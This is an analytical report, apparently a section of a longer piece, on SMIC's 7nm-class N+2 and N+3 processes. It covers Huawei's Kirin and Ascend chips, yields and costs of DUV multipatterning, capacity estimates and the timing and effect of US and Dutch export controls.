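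This small gain fits Liang Mong Song's 2020 forecast that N+2 would improve on N+1 only in performance. Between the mining chip and the phone chip, SMIC advanced mainly by making a more demanding kind of chip, with very little shrinking.

### Larger memory cells

N+2 compares less well in memory. Ahmad and Wagner write that its bitcells were unusually large for a 7nm-class process. They don't give a size, but their other measurements allow a rough estimate. A 128 KiB block of system cache shrank from 0.0477 mm² in the Kirin 9020, made on N+2, to 0.0392 mm² in its successor, made on N+3. They put N+3's densest bitcell at 0.026 µm². If the bitcells shrank in the same proportion as the blocks, N+2's were about 0.032 µm², or roughly 17% larger than N7's 0.027 µm².

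N+2's larger bitcells add little area to a phone chip. The memory blocks in the Kirin 9020's two largest caches total about 7.3 mm², or 5% of the die. Shrinking them all in line with N7's smaller bitcells would save roughly 1 mm². The difference would matter more on a chip with a larger share of memory.

SMIC's reason for making the cells so large isn't known. Larger bitcells are generally easier to make reliably, and SMIC most needed to show reliability after making a mining chip with hardly any memory. The size may therefore have been a sensible choice as well as a weakness.

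### The misleading match with the Kirin 9000

TechInsights noted that the Kirin 9000s die was only 2% larger than that of its predecessor, the Kirin 9000, at 105 mm². It is tempting to conclude that SMIC had come close to the process behind the older chip. That process was TSMC's N5, a full generation beyond N7, as TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s GFCV120 SMIC 7nm (N+2) FinFET Process* confirms. (Tom's Hardware wrongly places the Kirin 9000 on N7+, which would make the gap look much smaller.)

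Die size measures how much silicon a chip uses, not how much circuitry is on it. The two chips have different layouts, and Huawei replaced the CPU and graphics cores with its own. It also cut the AI processor from three cores to two, probably to save area, according to Ahmad and Wagner.

The forum thread lists the Kirin 9000 at 15.3 billion transistors, or 146 million per square millimetre. At N+2's calculated density, a 107 mm² die would hold about 10 billion. This estimate is rough because real chips don't mix their cells in the formula's proportions, but only a very large error could account for a gap of 5 billion. Angstronomics calculates 137.6 MTr/mm² for N5, nearly 50% more than for N+2.

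### Speed and power

Density is much easier to compare than speed, because the results of a phone speed test depend on the circuit design, clock settings and cooling as well as the process. No one has published a test of the same design on both N+2 and N7.

Patel and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of the process by comparing the small cores in the Kirin 9000s with those in Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 of 2022. Both chips use Arm's licensed A510 design, but Samsung made the Qualcomm chip on 4LPX, nominally a much more advanced process. The two versions of the core were "effectively on par" in speed and power. This is a good result for SMIC, but Samsung's process had a poor reputation, and a small core running at about 1.5 GHz is not a demanding test of a process.

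The larger cores did worse. Gizchina's *Kirin 9000S CPU-GPU Performance Breakdown* (2023), relaying tests by the reviewers Geek Bay, reports that the biggest core ran at 2.62 GHz, was slower than the equivalent core in the Snapdragon 888 and drew about 1 W more. Gadgetbyte Nepal's *Huawei Kirin 9000S* describes the chip's energy use as better than the Snapdragon 888's but not as good as that of the Snapdragon 865 or the older Kirin 9000.

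The Snapdragon 865 is the most useful of these rivals for comparison, because TSMC made it on N7P, a tuned version of N7 with the same design rules. If the test is right, a 2023 chip on N+2 was less efficient than an N7-family chip more than three years older. Huawei's core designs may explain part of the difference, so this is only modest evidence that N+2's transistors are worse than N7's.

PhoneArena's *Huawei's new Kirin 9010 SoC shows huge performance gap* cites a test in which a Kirin 9010 performance core was 30% slower than the big core of Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8+ Gen 1 at the same power. TSMC made the Snapdragon on a 4nm process, so the test shows how far Huawei was behind its competitors rather than how N+2 compares with N7.

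### Which controls applied when

The phone launched during a visit to China by Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, whose department runs the export controls. Chinese state media took the phone as proof that the controls had failed. Much of the later argument depends on dates, because SMIC must have made the chips before late August 2023 and developed the process well before that.

SMIC's Entity List entry of December 2020 had firmly blocked little besides EUV machines. A second US rule, issued in October 2022, went much further. According to CSIS, it barred suppliers from sending China anything under US export jurisdiction if they knew the buyer would use it to make logic chips at 16nm or below. It also restricted how Americans could help such factories, and it covered spare parts and maintenance. In practice, this stopped legal American shipments to the two Shanghai factories where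 SMIC makes its 14nm and 7nm chips, but SMIC could still buy from the Netherlands and Japan with few restrictions.

In 2023 the Dutch government began requiring ASML to get a licence to export the TWINSCAN NXT:2000i and all later immersion DUV machines, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023). CSIS says the rule took effect in September, after the phone was already on sale, and that ASML could complete deliveries under existing licences until the end of the year. The government stopped some of these deliveries by partly revoking a licence covering the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024).

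The Dutch rule did not cover the older NXT:1980i. Patel and colleagues pointed out that TSMC had used the original version of this machine to bring N7 up to more than 100,000 wafers a month. The United States moved to close this gap on 17 October 2023 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The rule took effect on 17 November, according to Covington's *US Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023). ASML understood it to restrict some "mid critical" immersion machines, but only for a limited number of advanced factories. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over licensing of the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i from the United States, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024).

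SMIC made the Mate 60 Pro's processor before the controls on DUV machines began, so the phone can't show whether those controls work. It is a fairer test of the earlier American rules.

### What the phone showed about the controls

Dan Hutcheson, TechInsights' vice chair, said the difficulty of making such a chip without EUV showed "the resilience of the country's chip technological ability". He called the achievement a challenge to the governments trying to hold China back and expected them to respond with tighter restrictions. Patel and colleagues wrote that the controls were failing.

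Raimondo, by contrast, told CBS News that "the export controls are working because that chip is not nearly as good", and that the chip was years behind what the United States had (quoted in Manners, 2024, *Huawei Mate 60 Pro processor made on SMIC 7nm N+2 process*).

She was right about the lag. Huawei had sold a phone with an N7 processor in 2018, five years earlier, and TechInsights put SMIC four years behind in 2023, according to its publication *The Chip Insider*. But that doesn't show that the controls caused the lag. SMIC was only starting to sell 14nm chips in late 2019, when TSMC's 7nm process was more than a year old and no rule yet kept SMIC from buying American equipment.

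Huawei's own record is a better argument for Raimondo's side. In 2020 Huawei had a phone chip on TSMC's N5. Three years later its flagship used a process about two thirds as dense, because the 2020 rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC and the Dutch refusal to license EUV had kept SMIC from catching up in the usual way.

The October 2022 rule had a more ambitious aim, which CSIS describes as pushing Chinese chipmaking back to a level before 14nm by cutting off factories' access to parts, service and advice. By that standard it had failed by September 2023, since SMIC had moved forward. CSIS doesn't find this surprising. SMIC had been working on N+2 since at least early 2020 and could reuse most of its 14nm equipment. Between November 2020 and April 2021, the Commerce Department also approved 188 licences, worth nearly $42 billion, for companies supplying SMIC.

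The chip was also less Chinese than the celebrations suggested. Industry experts told CSIS that China's toolmakers together could supply less than 10% of the types of advanced equipment that a 7nm factory needs. It is less clear what software Huawei used to design the chip. CSIS's sources thought it had most likely used pirated American programs, because it had announced its own tools for 14nm only in March 2023. Ahmad and Wagner, writing three years later, take the Kirin 9000s as evidence that Huawei already had working Chinese tools. Neither account offers direct proof, and Huawei could have used both American and Chinese software.

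## What multipatterning costs: yield, time and money, 2024 to 2026

TechInsights could measure N+2's features by taking apart the Mate 60 Pro's processor, but it could not measure how many chips SMIC scrapped for each one that worked. Yield, the share of chips that work, largely determines what each chip costs. The public figures for N+2's yield, price and output differ widely, and they come from unnamed insiders and analysts' models.

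### How extra steps add up

A metal layer with a 76 nm pitch needs one mask. A layer with a 40 nm pitch made using SADP may need three, one for the lines and two for the cuts, as well as a film deposition and more etching.

If a DUV machine exposes 250 wafers an hour, a thousand wafers take four hours with one mask and twelve with three. The extra hours are a bigger problem for SMIC than they were for TSMC, because export controls limit which machines SMIC can buy. Extra masks also make engineers wait longer to see whether a change has improved the yield. If each additional mask adds a day to a wafer's time in the factory, ten add ten days.

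Overlay errors build up when each pattern is aligned to the one before it. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so two alignment errors of 2.5 nm give a typical total of 3.5 nm, and three give 4.3 nm. At a 40 nm pitch, a cut has a margin of 10 nm, and a 4.3 nm error uses over 40% of it.

Every step can also leave a particle on the wafer or break a line. If each of 20 extra steps leaves 99.5% of the chips undamaged, about 90% survive all 20 (0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.90).

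Large chips suffer more, because each one offers defects a bigger target. If defects land at random, the yield is:

yield = exp(−area × defect density)

The table applies this formula to two assumed defect densities, neither of which is a measurement of SMIC's process.

| Chip | Area | Yield at 0.5 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.1 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining chip | 19 mm² | 91% | 98% |
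| Phone chip | 107 mm² | 59% | 90% |
| Large AI chip | 600 mm² | 5% | 55% |

A process can therefore be good enough for mining chips, expensive for phone chips and nearly useless for large AI chips. Extra steps widen the yield gap between small and large chips. If 20 extra steps ruin 10% of otherwise good phone chips, they ruin 43% of otherwise good 600 mm² chips.

The formula somewhat underestimates the usable yield of large chips. Defects tend to cluster, which leaves more chips without any. An AI chip also has many identical cores, so its maker can often disable a faulty one and still sell the chip.

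### Estimates of yield and price

In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that SMIC charged 40 to 50% more than TSMC for 7nm and 5nm products, and that its 7nm yield was less than a third of TSMC's. Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei* attributes the price figure to three people connected to Chinese chip designers, who are likely to know SMIC's prices better than its yields.

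Other estimates from around that time were higher. In the same month, Asia Times cited chip engineers who thought SMIC might achieve yields of 50% at 7nm and 30 to 40% at 5nm. *Huawei's Breakthrough 7nm Chips Projected at 50% Yield*, in Tom's Hardware, had given the same 7nm figure before the Mate 60 Pro came out.

A year later the Financial Times reported a yield of nearly 40% for Huawei's latest AI chips, up from 20% a year before. The newspaper cited "two people with knowledge of the matter", as quoted by Wccftech. According to TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025), the improvement made production of Huawei's Ascend AI chips profitable for the first time, and Huawei was aiming for a 60% yield, the industry standard for similar chips.

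These figures fit together better if the 2024 report was also about AI chips. A third of TSMC's yield can't be more than 33%, which contradicts the 50% estimates for phone chips. But the 20% yield that the Financial Times later gave for AI chips in early 2024 is a third of the 60% standard. If so, SMIC's phone chips may have been yielding 50% or more while its AI chips yielded far less.

If SMIC's price premium applies to whole wafers, which is how foundries usually charge, low yield further raises the price of each working chip. A customer paying 45% more per wafer and getting a third as many working chips pays about 4.4 times as much for each. With a 40% yield instead of 60%, each working chip costs about 2.2 times as much.

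No newer figure has replaced these. In March 2026 Reuters reported only that SMIC's 7nm yields "have remained weak", according to analysts.

### Which Ascend dies SMIC made

A bigger problem with the 40% figure is that SMIC may not have made all the chips it describes. The Ascend 910B contains one processor die and the 910C contains two. In early 2025 TrendForce relayed reports that SMIC made the 910C's dies on N+2, but Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* reports that a later teardown found a TSMC die instead.

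Huawei had got around export controls to stockpile more than 2.9 million TSMC dies, according to SemiAnalysis figures in The Decoder. SemiAnalysis estimated that this was enough for 800,000 Ascend 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, and that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. The TSMC dies could have supplied all 1.3 million of those chips, so the shipments are no evidence of how many working dies SMIC produced.

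SMIC probably also made 910-series dies. 3dtested says SMIC could produce them in significant volumes by late 2025, but how many it made is unknown. Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* and the research group Epoch AI both say that SMIC makes the Ascend 950, Huawei's main AI chip of 2026, on N+3.

### How many wafers

Estimates of SMIC's capacity differ by more than a factor of two. SemiAnalysis expected nearly 50,000 wafers a month of "advanced node capacity" in 2025. 3dtested projects 45,000 by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. But two people told Nikkei Asia in early 2026 that China as a whole was producing fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers, presumably per month, and wanted to reach 100,000 within one or two years.

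The estimates may differ partly because Nikkei Asia counts only processes at 10nm and below as advanced, while the higher estimates may include SMIC's 14nm lines. Output also lags capacity because a new production line takes time to fill. Nikkei Asia's figure is probably the better guide for 7nm-class wafers alone. SMIC planned to double its 7nm capacity in 2026, according to an August 2025 Financial Times report cited by TrendForce (2025).

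### Is DUV really the expensive option?

Fred Chen, writing on the industry site SemiWiki, argues that multipatterning with DUV costs less than most people assume. Using patterning costs from a 2021 industry workshop, Chen concludes that two DUV exposures are much cheaper than one EUV exposure, and that four are cheaper than two EUV exposures. By Chen's figures, two DUV exposures use half as much energy as one EUV exposure, SADP uses about two thirds as much, and four DUV exposures use just under 85% as much.

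Chen also argues that EUV would not replace all the steps with one. At a 40 nm pitch the features are about 20 nm wide, narrower than the roughly 25 nm blur of an EUV machine, so Chen assumes the foundry would still cut the lines in a separate exposure.

TSMC's choices help show what multipatterning costs, because it was free to use either DUV alone or EUV. It was already mass-producing N7 with DUV alone when it moved some layers to EUV in N7+ and N6. Resolution can't have been the reason in N6, because its finest metal layers kept N7's pitch of about 40 nm. TSMC didn't need EUV for N6's higher density either, since that comes mostly from single diffusion breaks like those SMIC has made with DUV since N+1.

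Two explanations remain for TSMC's choice. It may have expected that fewer steps would save time and improve yield, which would count against Chen's argument, or it may have wanted practice with EUV before N5, which depended on it much more. Ahmad and Wagner note that Huawei was the only customer for N7+, so few chip designers evidently adopted EUV at first. TSMC's choice is therefore only moderate evidence that EUV was cheaper at this generation.

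The more important weakness in Chen's comparison is that it uses the cost per processed layer rather than per working chip. Suppose DUV cuts the cost of a wafer by 5%, but its extra steps ruin 10% of the chips that would otherwise work. Each working chip then costs about 6% more (0.95 / 0.90).

Even so, Chen's argument is a good reason not to blame double patterning for all of SMIC's problems. N+2's metal layers need no finer patterning than N7's, and TSMC made N7 in high volume. If SMIC's yield really was a third of TSMC's, most of the difference must come from experience, equipment and access to service and parts.

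### N+3 and the rising price of density

The argument for DUV gets weaker as pitches shrink. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (December 2025) identified N+3 in the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max, and found the process still well short of commercial 5nm.

Ahmad and Wagner measured a pitch of 32.5 nm in the newer process's lowest metal layer, which is below the 38 nm floor for double patterning. The shape of the wires is consistent with self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP). N+2 probably needed SAQP only for its fins, so SMIC has now extended its most demanding patterning method to the wiring. The margin for placing a cut also shrinks from 10 nm to about 8 nm. The next two metal layers, at 38 and 40 nm, are at the limit of double patterning.

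In return, N+3 reaches 113.4 million transistors per mm², about 5% more than N6's 107.7 and 22% more than the 93 calculated for N+2. SMIC also shortened the cells from 252 to 228 nm and placed contacts directly over the active part of the gate, which N6 does not do. But if N+3's yield is more than 18% below N+2's for chips of the same size, an N+3 wafer has fewer working transistors than an N+2 wafer.

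Density has not made SMIC's chips as efficient as the leading ones. In tests compiled by Ahmad and Wagner, the Kirin 9030's fastest core drew 4.5 W, while an Apple efficiency core did 20% more integer work on 1 W. Apple's chip is made on a process several generations newer. Apple's M1 of 2020 is a fairer comparison in age, and its fast core was 57% faster than Huawei's at about the same power. Huawei's core designs explain some of both gaps, so neither gap reflects N+3 alone.

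Denser processes would cost still more. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a hypothetical N+4 could match the density of TSMC's N5 but would probably need SAQP on more metal layers. SemiWiki mentions Chinese research on 5nm that considered using six masks for a single layer. The engineers cited by Asia Times thought 5nm chips made with DUV could cost several times as much as those made with EUV. *EUV Machinery To Remain Paramount For China's Commercial Chip Rise* (Sohail, 2026) reports that Frank Rohmund of Zeiss, which makes optics for ASML, said the approach is viable only with large subsidies. Zeiss benefits from EUV sales, but people without that interest share its view.

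### Can N+3 make large AI chips?

In March 2026, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* concluded that N+3 would "not be a viable solution for data center AI chips". It expected poor yields because the process was new, DUV had its limits, and AI chips are much larger than phone chips.

Huawei moved from two dies of about 665 mm² in the Ascend 910C to two of about 400 mm² in the 950, according to Epoch AI, which thinks yield was the likely reason. If 60% of Kirin 9030 chips worked, at about 140 mm² each, the yield formula implies that 23% of 400 mm² dies would work, but only 9% of 665 mm² dies. TechInsights itself wrote two months later, in *The $100 Billion Question* (2026), that smaller dies with advanced packaging could reach reasonable yields and be commercially viable.

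A yield of 23% would be poor, but Huawei could still make enough chips. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 includes about 1.07 million Ascend 950s, which need 2.14 million dies. A wafer holds roughly 140 dies of that size, of which about 32 would work, so Huawei would need around 5,500 wafers a month, which is within even Nikkei Asia's low figure for output. TechInsights' doubt is therefore more convincing as a warning about cost than as a prediction that Huawei could not produce the chips.

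It also helps explain why analysts now see memory as Huawei's tighter limit. AI chips usually need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory dies mounted close to the processor, and China makes little of it. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) called high-bandwidth memory the bottleneck, and Epoch AI reached the same conclusion for 2026.

### Late 2026: more customers, a second foundry and Chinese machines

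For other Chinese chip designers, SMIC's capacity is a more immediate constraint than design skill, according to *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026). Two people told Nikkei Asia that central and local governments help decide how much capacity each company gets. Huawei has the most support, followed by companies such as Cambricon and Alibaba's chip arm, T-Head.

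SMIC's results also show strong demand, but not specifically for 7nm. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that its factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and that it was raising prices. Revenue rose again to a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter. However, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports that co-CEO Zhao Haijun credited products such as power-management, specialty memory and controller chips, which foundries generally make on older processes.

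Reuters reported in March 2026 that Huali, the contract chipmaking business of Hua Hong Group, was preparing a 7nm process in Shanghai with Huawei's help, which would make Huali a second supplier. It planned to start with a few thousand wafers a month by the end of the year. Reuters could not establish how Hua Hong obtained the technology. In June Ahmad and Wagner wrote that SMIC was licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong at the government's direction. A licence would explain how Hua Hong moved so quickly from 22nm, but Ahmad and Wagner give no source.

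TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Moves to Block Chip Tool Shipments to China No.2 Foundry* (2026) reports that the U.S. Commerce Department told American toolmakers to stop shipments to two Hua Hong plants, and that Huawei plans to move some of its AI chip production there from SMIC.

Both foundries would be less exposed to such orders if they could buy Chinese lithography machines. TrendForce's *U.S. Think Tank Flags DUVi Loopholes as China Pushes Toward Advanced Chips* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that SMIC has been testing an immersion DUV machine from Yuliangsheng, a Chinese startup. The machine is rated for 28nm, and SMIC would use multipatterning to reach 7nm. TransMedia's *Esta es la empresa china que ya tiene la codiciada máquina* (July 2026) reported that another company, Shanghai Aishengna, had begun small-scale production of immersion machines, with Huawei as the first customer.

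It is hard to tell from a 28nm rating whether a machine's overlay is good enough for N+2, and TrendForce gives no overlay figure for Yuliangsheng's machine. SMIC still makes its 7nm chips on ASML's machines, which need maintenance from ASML about every six months. The Center for a New American Security report that TrendForce describes suggests that China's immersion machines would deteriorate sharply within a year without this service. Chinese factories also depend on imported materials. Chinese suppliers hold less than 1% of the market for the light-sensitive coating that immersion machines use, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026).
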